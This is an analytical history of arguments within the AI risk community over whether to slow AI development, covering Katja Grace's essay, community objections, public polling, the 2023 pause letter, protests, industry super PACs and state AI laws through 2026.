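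His readiness to turn the dial up is perhaps the best evidence that some people in the community sympathised with technology strongly enough to affect their tactics. If one dial controls everything, a campaign against AI also makes it harder to build houses and power stations, and anyone who cares about those things will hesitate to join it. But the theory is doubtful. Several readers objected to it, one arguing that it comes true only if enough people act as though it were. Governments also treat some technologies quite differently from others. The European Union has been much stricter than the United States about genetically modified crops, while France, one of its biggest members, gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

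### A presumption in favour of technology

Every year LessWrong's users vote on which posts have best stood the test of time. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists Grace's essay fourth out of 168 eligible posts. Voters judged how good and important each post was, so some may have voted for the essay without agreeing with it. But its high ranking shows that the community was willing to hear arguments for slowing technology.

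A reviewer who had read an early draft defended his hesitation about it. He thought that most of Grace's arguments were good and that the essay had probably been very influential, since slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time she published it. But he also thought that technological progress had been "the central driving force behind humanity's success", and that this should create a huge prior against stopping almost any technology, meaning a strong presumption held before looking at the particular case.

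The reviewer complained that the arguments against AI that were winning support were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romantic relationships, and that anyone who accepts such arguments will end up opposing a large part of technological progress. He was tempted to ally with the people making them and thought this was probably a good idea, but he worried that it is hard to be in an alliance without starting to confuse your allies' beliefs with your own.

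The best defence of the community's outlook is that people have been alarmed by a great many inventions, most of which turned out well, so general alarm about the next one is weak evidence against it. A good argument against a new technology has to be one that would not have applied equally well to trains or electric light. The argument about extinction passes this test, because trains do not have goals and cannot outwit the people who run them. Someone who has already concluded that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone therefore can't cite the record of past inventions as a reason to leave the labs alone. That record is still a good reason to choose allies carefully and to avoid arguments that would count against any new technology.

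Grace appealed to a different presumption, that the less thought people have given to a question, the more they should stick to actions that look good on almost any view. She contrasted these with actions that are good only if a very specific and clever theory is correct, and terrible if it isn't. She put slowing dangerous technology in the first group and speeding up an arms race between superpowers in the second. On slowing AI, she argued, people seemed to adopt the clever theory immediately and then stop thinking. Her presumption conflicts with the reviewer's less than it seems to, because it is about technologies that people already have reason to think dangerous, but for the same reason it can't persuade someone who doubts that AI is one of them.

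### Other technologies that people held back

Grace also thought that people assumed slowing a technology would be radical and unheard-of. Nick Bostrom had proposed a related idea, the "technological completion conjecture", that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if that's true, it could take centuries, so the conjecture doesn't imply that delay is impossible.

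She replied with a list of valuable technologies that she guessed were moving much more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. Besides the strep A vaccine and nuclear power, it included fracking, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Human genetic modification is the most useful example for the argument about China, because countries barely pursue it even though it might make them more competitive. A European convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes to the human genome, but it does not bind China or the United States, and there is no worldwide treaty. China still imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

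Another reviewer of her essay drew a similar lesson. In July 2021 he had told Yudkowsky that he wished they could make dangerous research really embarrassing, and as he remembered it, Yudkowsky replied that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer had come to disagree, because he thought that engineering human genes is embarrassing in our culture but could easily have become exciting in a slightly different one.

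Grace added that technologies often develop slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930, but nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Grace inferred that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

She offered the list quickly, and its examples vary in quality. The strep A example is broadly accurate. American regulators prohibited strep A material in vaccines after doctors in the late 1960s reported rheumatic fever in children who had received an experimental vaccine. They did not repeal the rule until the mid-2000s, after small human trials had resumed. But the ban can't account for the whole delay, because there was still no vaccine on the market two decades after the repeal, partly because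 the science is hard and partly because most of the victims live in poor countries.

Recombinant DNA technology, which combines genes from different species, is a weaker example of caution holding a technology back, because the delay was short. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety precautions. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar is still a good precedent for scientists halting their own work until they can do it safely.

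In her 2026 post, Grace asked people who say that nobody can prevent progress whether they think the FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, doesn't slow down the pharmaceutical industry. She suggested that they might not count the FDA because it aims for safety and slows the industry only as a side effect, in which case the same arrangement would work for AI. If they mean only that nobody can stop a technology completely, she said, slowing it a lot would usually be enough.

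A commenter replied that AI combines three difficulties. First, voters care little about extinction from AI, scientists have not reached a consensus on it, and nobody can point to a disaster that would convince a newcomer. Second, any policy that prevented superintelligence would have massive economic costs. Third, many countries would have to act together quickly. The commenter claimed that none of her examples has all three. Nuclear power, for instance, had visible accidents that anyone could understand.

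Another participant answered that the economic costs would mostly be lost opportunities, since nobody was proposing to take away the AI models that people already used. Many restricted technologies, the participant added, had involved similar costs. The objection that the public was not concerned was partly circular, because it inferred that the arguments couldn't win from the fact that they hadn't won yet. This seems right about 2022. Concern about nuclear power and modified crops also had to start somewhere, and a community that had spent years thinking about AI was well placed to start it. But the commenter was right that Grace's list gives little guidance about speed, because most of her examples did not require several rival governments to act within a few years.

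### Regulators who do not understand AI

Some people told Grace that regulators would not understand advanced AI, and so would make the wrong rules and then cling to them. She answered that slowing something down takes very little understanding. People need to know much less about a car, a country or a conversation to mess it up than to make it run well. When governments regulate a field badly, many things in it usually happen more slowly than people hoped. Public opposition has likewise seriously impaired genetic engineering, though most of the opponents don't know how it works.

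Libertarians commonly complain that clumsy officials strangle industries, and anyone who believes this should expect them to strangle AI too. Alexander gave the expectation of "burdensome rules that hamstring the industry" as one reason somebody might ask for regulation. Distrust of regulators is a good reason to oppose rules on things one wants more of, but it should have made regulation more attractive to people who feared that AI would kill everyone and wanted it to arrive later, unless they also thought the rules would slow the wrong things.

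One LessWrong reader wrote in 2026 that slowing AI is valuable only if it doesn't also slow safety research. He was confident that the American government would burden AI companies with red tape and compliance officers, but not that it would spare safety research, which he strongly suspected might suffer more than other AI work. Comparing Anthropic's conduct with the government's, he did not wish the government had been given more control.

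He offered no evidence that safety research would suffer more, and much of it uses small models that no sensible rule would restrict. But he identified the main weakness in Grace's answer, which is that it works for only some ways of slowing AI. Officials can limit the supply of chips or tax large training runs without knowing much about how models work internally. If they instead halt a system until its makers show that it is safe, they have to judge whether the makers have done so, and an ignorant regulator could reject a safe system or accept a reassuring report about a dangerous one.

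## An unspoken rule, and low expectations of the public

The arguments about friendship, races and regulation apply only to people who considered slowing AI and decided against it. lc and Grace suspected that many people never did. They thought the subject made people uncomfortable, so people moved on before they had any reasons, and found reasons later if pressed. This would explain why Grace's friends gave up their objections fairly easily, and why Alexander found no plan when he asked for one.

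The claim is hard to check because there is usually little record of what people didn't think about. The best evidence is an argument in the comments under lc's post in April 2022.

### lc's proposal

lc started from Israel's response to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has sophisticated missile defences, but on lc's account its planners doubt that they would stop enough of a nuclear attack. It therefore also tries to delay the programme, through sanctions by its allies, sabotage, and attempts to get nuclear scientists to defect. An Israeli strategist would not be impressed to hear that Iran will get the bomb eventually. Iran might never get it, and until it does, Israelis go on living.

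lc thought alignment research was like the missile defences. The goal was to prevent or delay a catastrophe, and a complete mathematical theory of artificial minds was only one means to that end. The more pessimistic people were about alignment, the more of their time they should spend on delay. Yet people who had given their whole working lives to preventing an AI catastrophe put little effort into persuading DeepMind's researchers to stop.

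lc wanted somebody to found an institution that would talk to capabilities researchers, more than once if necessary. It could compare different ways of approaching them, work out whose research really brought AGI closer, and help people who quit to find other careers. lc offered the hour-long argument with EleutherAI as a sample of the work, and begged readers to set the institution up, not having the gumption to do it alone.

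One commenter thought the comparison with Iran failed because Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas if DeepMind closed, other labs would hire its staff and researchers in neighbouring fields could retrain. lc answered that only a few organisations were making real progress towards AGI, and that the important ideas came from their published research. lc also conceded that delaying tactics would probably stop working if it became common knowledge that anyone could build AGI for between one and ten billion dollars. So the plan depended on acting early, and it became less useful with each year that people didn't discuss it.

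### Whether there was a taboo

lc reported that this way of thinking was taboo. A commenter, apparently Kokotajlo, flatly denied it. He had discussed the idea with various people on and off for five years, and they had taken it seriously even when they disagreed.

Another commenter sided with lc and felt "inhibited" when trying to think about the subject, in a way that was hard to describe. It was like wanting to ask a stranger an inane question, or like being questioned by a shop clerk about a pile of canned food early in the Covid pandemic. The second comparison seems to refer to an episode in *The feeling of breaking an Overton window*, a LessWrong post from early 2021. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming strange.) In late February 2020, the writer went to a grocery store at two in the morning and bought about $1,000 of mostly canned and dry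 goods. The cashier asked whether the writer was worried about "that virus", and the writer began to make up something close to a lie, though it was unclear whom the lie would have protected. The writer made an effort and said yes. The cashier was curious and said she would probably stock up too.

The writer was right about the virus and the cashier didn't mind hearing it, so there had been nothing to fear. Someone in Berkeley might have been just as reluctant to suggest slowing AI, even if they had no argument against slowing it and nobody in the room would have objected.

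A third commenter's explanation was that effective altruists had an unwritten rule, strictly enforced and never acknowledged, of tolerating the people in charge and not making enemies of powerful groups. The commenter alleged, without giving evidence, that a leading effective altruist organisation had quietly kept people out of a documentary about Covid for speaking too disrespectfully about governments. The other example was Byrnes's comment at the top of the same page, which warned against alienating researchers. That is a poor example of an unspoken rule, because Byrnes gave his reasons openly and anyone could reply to them.

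Someone else found the idea obvious and had long been surprised that people didn't discuss it more. This person felt no inhibition about brainstorming, but perhaps some about trying it, because a clumsy attempt could make later ones harder. lc then conceded, "You're right that it's not actually taboo", and claimed only to have met a lot of weird resistance. The post now says "quasi-taboo". Grace used the same word in December and said that the quasi-taboo itself needed explaining. She guessed that people saw slowing AI as uncooperative and associated it with antisocial methods.

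These reports are decent evidence that some people felt inhibited, since nobody had an obvious reason to invent the feeling. They can also be reconciled, because a well-known member of the community could discuss a drastic idea with trusted colleagues for years while a newcomer who raised it got odd looks. lc was something of an outsider to this work and had not heard of the dozens of people at groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI who were already trying to influence governments and, to a lesser extent, labs.

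But such comments cannot show how common the feeling was. People who join a discussion about a taboo are the ones who find the topic interesting, and somebody who had never thought of slowing AI would have no inhibition to report. The comments also can't show that the inhibition made much difference. Kokotajlo, if he was the commenter, had discussed the idea freely for five years and spent most of that time arguing against it. The person who felt free to brainstorm had not started a project either. Both felt free of the supposed taboo and still did nothing to slow AI, so there must have been other causes.

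One reader took the nearly 650 points for lc's post as a sign that the consensus against the idea might never have been real. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately doubt a norm but follow it because each thinks the others believe in it. Grace describes a similar mechanism when she discusses political correctness. A norm can survive with few sincere believers if people expect punishment for failing to enforce it. She meant this as a way that disapproval of dangerous AI might spread, but it could equally have kept people quiet about slowing AI. Voting takes little effort, though, and some of lc's readers may have enjoyed the post without wanting anyone to act on it.

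A few people may have had more concrete reasons to keep quiet. One commenter on Grace's essay wrote that for people in some jobs, calling for the suppression of AI research was close to treason, and that merely associating with those who did could cost them a promotion. Another reader found this too vague to take seriously. The claim may be true of some people who worked for the military or the intelligence services, but most of the community did not work for either.

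### How the thought gets dropped

Grace thought people often abandoned the idea of slowing down AI because of what they imagined it would involve. Some imagined industrial sabotage or terrorism, which decent people don't want to think about for long. Others imagined a perfect agreement among all the countries of the world, and dismissed that as a fantasy. Some replies to lc's post reflected the first of these assumptions. lc had asked for polite persuasion, but one reader pleaded with people not to harm AI researchers, and another thought the post had reached some of the conclusions of the Unabomber, who killed people with letter bombs. lc had invited this a little by choosing Israel as the model.

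Grace answered these pictures with a list of dull alternatives, such as agreements between labs. Several require no official power. People can decline to spend their careers or millions on advancing AI. They can produce convincing demonstrations of the risks, write opinion pieces, go on television, or write science fiction, which she thought had helped repeatedly. A lab can slow its competitors by publishing less useful research.

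She also suspected, without much confidence, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any finite quantity as either zero or infinite. If a delay can't last forever, they count it as no delay. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless. They also assume that the economic incentives to build AI are so strong that no ordinary deterrent could work on anyone.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that five groups could build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds this year is 67%. A law that stops three of the groups lowers that chance to 36% and raises the average wait from about a year and a half to nearly three years. Whether the extra time is worth having depends on what people would do with it. Someone who thinks alignment will take another thirty years may reasonably say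 that it isn't, but only after estimating the delay. Grace's complaint was that people rounded the delay to zero instead of estimating it.

The last part of Grace's account is a "can't-do attitude", which other people call the cheems mindset, after an internet meme. She illustrates it with a friend who wouldn't go to the beach. A friend without this attitude would agree at once, then find towels, transport and, if necessary, a beach. Grace encountered the attitude when she talked about slowing AI, but not in technical work.

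This attitude appears in politics but not in mathematics, so it probably comes more from experience than from temperament. One commenter on her essay suspected that many people in AI safety were uncomfortable with politics and unused to it, had a very low opinion of what governments can do, and believed that their strengths lay elsewhere. In a later LessWrong discussion, a participant said they had felt "learned helplessness" about explaining AI risk to people outside the movement, but had largely got over it after two or three years of practice. If that is typical, people expected to fail at politics partly because they had never tried it, and that expectation kept them from trying.

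### Whether outsiders would understand

Many people told Grace that trying to convince the world was hopeless. They thought the argument for AI risk was so sophisticated that only the cleverest people could follow it. They reasoned that since professors on Twitter rejected it, the general public and foreign governments surely would too.

Some of this pessimism came from experience. A commenter under lc's post had grown up around cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The commenter said that dozens of brilliant and passionate people had argued for it, only made it look more fringe, and then blamed the public for being stupid.

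Andrew Critch, a researcher who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, complained about low expectations of the public in a comment on Grace's essay. For years he had been telling people that the case for AI risk was easy to understand. Things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. He had tried this argument on Uber drivers, academics and people he met at social events. But he found it "fraught" to suggest on LessWrong that outsiders might recognise the danger and be worth coordinating with. One commenter called his complaint a "hyperbolic and unfair accusation", because the whole field of AI governance rested on the idea that outsiders could understand the danger and help. Another said that governance work was well respected in Berkeley's AI safety circles.

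Critch's critics had a better argument than his complaint suggests. In a popular reply to one of his earlier posts, which he cited, a critic asked why governments would act together against frightening AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. The danger of such research is obvious to ordinary people. It had no powerful supporters that the critics knew of, and the world had just been through a pandemic that some people blamed on it, yet governments were still paying for it. So governments might do nothing about AI risk even if outsiders understood it well.

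A reader answered that the United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China at great cost, and had never taken a comparable step against dangerous biology. The restrictions showed that Washington could act on AI, though it acted to stay ahead of China, not to slow AI down. The biological example has also weakened since then. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause in funding for the rest until officials had written a new policy. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began.

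Grace's best evidence that experts could be convinced was AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 answered at least part of the survey. The "5 to 10%" in her essay combines the median answers of two groups. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and its median was 5%. The other estimated the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because it covers only one cause of the same outcome, so the answers must have depended on the wording or on who got which question. A repeat in 2023 with 2,778 researchers produced the same two medians.

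The figures undermine the claim that experts found the idea absurd. The typical respondent already put the risk at one in twenty, so it would be odd to say that AI professors can't be convinced it is serious. But the figures are rough, and they don't show that researchers were ready to do anything about the risk.

Grace also couldn't remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora gave her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI. A driver in Santiago agreed excitedly, and had a copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book about the future of humanity, open on the front seat. She explained the problem to her therapist, who had thought she might be catastrophising, and felt the conversation went okay, "though we may need to discuss again". She guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the community, who had a reputation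 to defend, and that people further away would readily find superintelligent robots worrying. She thought many people didn't know that engineers train AI systems rather than program them and can't fully explain how they work, and that learning this might worry them more.

All three people were providing her with a service, and few service workers argue with a customer. Agreement in conversation may also not last. A participant in the later LessWrong discussion worried that people at a party would agree with everything he said about AI and forget it as soon as they were with other people. Another of Grace's readers recommended polling a proper sample instead of Uber drivers.

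### What people told pollsters

Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023. In June 2025, of 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned and 10% more excited. The rise in the eight months after Grace published her essay is hard to reconcile with the belief that nobody could change public opinion. But ChatGPT probably changed it far more than anything the community wrote, and Pew's question about daily life brings to mind customer service and homework more than extinction.

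Other polls in 2025 were more directly about slowing AI. In the spring, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. 80% said yes, and 9% preferred to develop AI quickly even with fewer rules. In the autumn, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. This is almost exactly the third thing Grace meant by slowing AI. The institute campaigns against the unrestrained development of AI, so it may have chosen wording that favours its side.

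In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which recruits its panel from a random sample of American households, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while about half said this about promoting innovation. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that the interviews took place from 24 to 28 September, and that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

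The poll came after a summer of rogue AI agents, so it doesn't show how the same people would have answered in 2022. It does show that ordinary people can worry about losing control of AI, a worry that was supposed to be too subtle for them. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had predicted that even people who believed AI was very dangerous would still want it, because they were mostly selfish and the possible gains were so large.

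That prediction was partly right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, because they expected medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

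Respondents did not have to choose between slowing down and keeping a lead, but a politician would, and opponents of any slowdown would be sure to mention China. One reader of Grace's essay had asked for polls that included such counterarguments, since support for an expensive programme often collapses when the pollster mentions the taxes that would pay for it. Another, who seemed to know polling well, said that people tend to make up an opinion on the spot when asked about an unfamiliar subject.

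Even people with firm opinions about AI may not vote on them. According to Pointer, 23% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so many people who wanted slower AI had no obvious party to vote for. Many of them also cared more about jobs than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was self-driving trucks. He mentioned *Terminator* too, but said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

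A policy can get much less support in a vote than in polls, as gun control has. National polls regularly find that more than 80% of Americans support background checks on all gun sales. But in 2016 a Maine referendum to require them failed with 48% of the vote, and a similar measure in Nevada passed the same day by less than one percentage point. Gun owners had strong feelings and an organised lobby, and voters had to judge the details of a particular law. AI companies would also have money and lobbyists to fight a law that slowed them down, so the vote for any particular limit might be much smaller than the 64% who thought AI was moving too fast.

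## What followed when some did oppose the companies

Public opposition to the labs began in the spring of 2023, which first made it possible to check the cautious predictions of 2022. Members of the AI risk community had expected opposition to alienate the labs and other AI researchers, and many doubted that it would produce useful laws. Once a campaign existed, some also complained that it was making people in the community reason badly.

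### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key company, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

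Business Insider reported that the open letter drew 1,125 signatures in the first days, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the number eventually passed 31,000. Mila confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that its founder, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, had also signed. No lab stopped training. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date.

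Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He also wanted governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war.

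Effective altruists argued about the article on their forum under the same title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One called the threat of airstrikes insane unless doom was nearly certain, and asked how likely a nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre. Another answered that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. A third expected the article to alienate people. Someone else replied that friends and family outside the movement had become noticeably more worried over the previous few months, and that readers who had used ChatGPT would understand the danger without much help. In a separate discussion, one commenter recalled a Chinese programmer asking him whether the nuclear threat was real. The programmer thought that if it was, his government would build bomb-proof bunkers and race for strong AI inside them.

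Joep Meindertsma founded the first protest group, PauseAI, in the Netherlands that spring, and its members demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May. In September Holly Elmore led a protest at Meta's office in San Francisco against the company's release of model weights, the files that let anyone run a model.

The Effective Altruism Forum held an AI Pause Debate Week the same month. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with another contributor, David Manheim, that the world needed an agreement between many countries to pause large training runs. Opponents argued that one defiant country could undo an indefinite pause, and that enforcing it for a century would gradually require something like a world police state. One reply was that North Korea did get nuclear weapons, but decades later than it otherwise would have, and that decades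 might be enough for alignment.

### "Am I taking crazy pills?"

Most effective altruists still didn't campaign. On 15 August 2023, Kyriacos (2023) asked the forum in *Am I taking crazy pills?* why effective altruists were not pushing for an indefinite pause. In the most popular answer, Larks suspected that most effective altruists who worried about extinction would press a magic button that paused AI everywhere, but didn't think campaigning for a pause was the best use of their time.

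This answer helps to explain why, as Alexander had noticed, people agreed with essays about slowing AI and then did nothing. It is also hard to assess without comparing what campaigning and research would each have achieved. Extra effort usually achieves most where few people have tried, and in 2023 there were far fewer pause campaigners than alignment researchers. Larks may have been right that a researcher's next hour was better spent on research, but that would not have been equally true of everyone who worried about AI.

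Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked at AI Impacts, would also have pressed the button, but he objected that partial success would probably do harm. A slowdown might cover only some countries, end too early, leave loopholes, or hold back the careful labs more than the others. That would leave more labs near the front, some of them less cautious, and build up an overhang. Kyriacos replied that the leading labs were far ahead and that Stein-Perlman seemed to want a perfect strategy or none. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over Meta and others. He preferred steps that would support a lasting system, such as worldwide monitoring of computing power and tests for dangerous capabilities during training.

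Kyriacos expected AGI in about ten years, and Stein-Perlman thought there was an even chance of human-level AI within nine, so their disagreement did not come from a difference about urgency. Friendship with the labs is also an unlikely explanation for Stein-Perlman's position, because he later ran a website that graded the labs' safety practices, mostly harshly.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped direct hundreds of millions of dollars of effective altruist grants, took a similar position that autumn in *We're Not Ready*. He said the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which gives sceptics reason to suspect another motive, but his stated reason was the same as Stein-Perlman's.

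Kyriacos also said that people who asked for grants to campaign for a pause had a "dismal success rate", but he gave no figures. If he was right, donors were responsible for some of the inaction, and a few sceptical grant-makers could have kept many willing people from working on a pause full time. An organiser of PauseAI later felt betrayed by effective altruists, because it seemed to her that they rejected public campaigning out of a preference for desk work. Other critics attributed this to the salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI.

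### How much Grace's essay changed

The LessWrong reviewer who thought Grace's essay had been very influential based this mainly on timing, since his own strategy and other people's had shifted around then. But she published it three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months before GPT-4, so either the essay or the new models could explain the shift.

Some of the interest is older than either. lc's post and Alexander's essay both came out before ChatGPT, and the reviewer had read a draft of Grace's essay around the middle of 2022. Grace wrote that other people had recently begun to see the neglect as a mistake. Her essay influenced people inside the community. Stein-Perlman compiled a series of posts on slowing AI, which another forum user recommended to Kyriacos as the best collection on the subject. In 2023 Grace also took her argument to a wider public in *Moving Too Fast on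 AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, a TIME article in which she wrote that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself.

ChatGPT explains much better why everyone else paid attention. Tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, and few of them could have read a long essay on a research project's website. The Future of Life Institute had organised letters about AI since 2015, so there would probably have been a letter even if Grace had not written her essay. But if ChatGPT had not been released, the letter would probably have reached roughly the audience that already read LessWrong. The essay's most plausible effect was to make people who already feared AI more willing to support a slowdown once the public began to listen.

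### How the companies treated their critics

The letter did not break relations with the labs. In April 2023 Altman said that he agreed with parts of it but that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI announced its superalignment team five weeks later. This all followed the most hostile public criticism the labs had yet received from people who feared extinction.

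Researchers elsewhere did not turn away from safety research either. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 69% of machine learning researchers wanted society to give it more priority. When the survey was repeated in autumn 2023, after the letter, the TIME article and the first protests, 70% did. Byrnes and Alexander had feared that campaigners would make enemies of these researchers, but there is no sign of it in these figures. Much of the campaign was only a few months old, however, and no law yet restricted anyone's work.

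Real hostility came later, mainly from investors and OpenAI. In an October 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small non-profit that had supported an AI safety bill in California, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages, including those with legislators and its former employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior safety employee at OpenAI, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

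By then the industry had set up Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), it copied a cryptocurrency fund that punished candidates who opposed the industry and gave money to allies in both parties. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* thought the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone.

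Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the group spent $8 million against him, while Public First, a rival group, spent $15 million to help him. He lost the primary in June. Public First's funders included Anthropic and Dario Amodei, so a leading lab was paying to elect supporters of stricter regulation.

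The labs therefore split, which neither Alexander nor Byrnes had predicted. Someone who had kept quiet in 2022 to protect good relations with Anthropic had little to fear from supporting a modest law, while someone with friends at OpenAI had more reason to worry. But OpenAI fought bills much harder than it fought protests or TIME articles.

The money did not intimidate many people for long. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that the AI groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays Sledge's figures, reported that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race, but that only 5% of the industry's direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Bores said the attacks had helped draw attention to AI. In September, Brockman withdrew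 a planned gift of another $25 million.

In November, 10 of the 17 candidates whom Public First supported won, including the people who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, with 41 winners out of 48, but many of them held safe seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom the AI groups supported lost. The groups' biggest bet, Senator Darline Graham, lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

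*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the results as a warning to politicians who ally with the industry. That may be too strong, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that several Republicans backed by Public First also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's view of AI. The safest conclusion is that by late 2026 politicians could support AI regulation without obviously ruining their careers.

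### Laws that passed and laws that failed

Byrnes had expected politicians to protect a technology that promised jobs and cures, and the first official reaction seemed to support his prediction. On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth would die. She laughed and remarked on the reporter's delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. But Vice-President Harris summoned four chief executives to a meeting in May, and in October President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests.

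The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed the White House meetings, hearings in Congress, and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law among the developments that followed its letter. The letter may have contributed, but European governments had agreed to add general-purpose AI to the draft in December 2022, more than three months before the letter. The law took effect in August 2024 and makes companies assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most powerful models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the law's rules for high-risk uses of AI until late 2027 and 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

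In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047 with the support of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After obtaining changes, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

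A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

Byrnes was wrong that politicians would never regulate AI, but the laws that passed don't slow it much. A lab that publishes its safety rules and follows them can still train a model of any size. SB 1047, which failed, came closer to the third item in Grace's definition, a halt until safety is proven. Some campaigners chose modest laws because they thought these had a chance, so it is unknown how a serious attempt at a compulsory pause would have fared.

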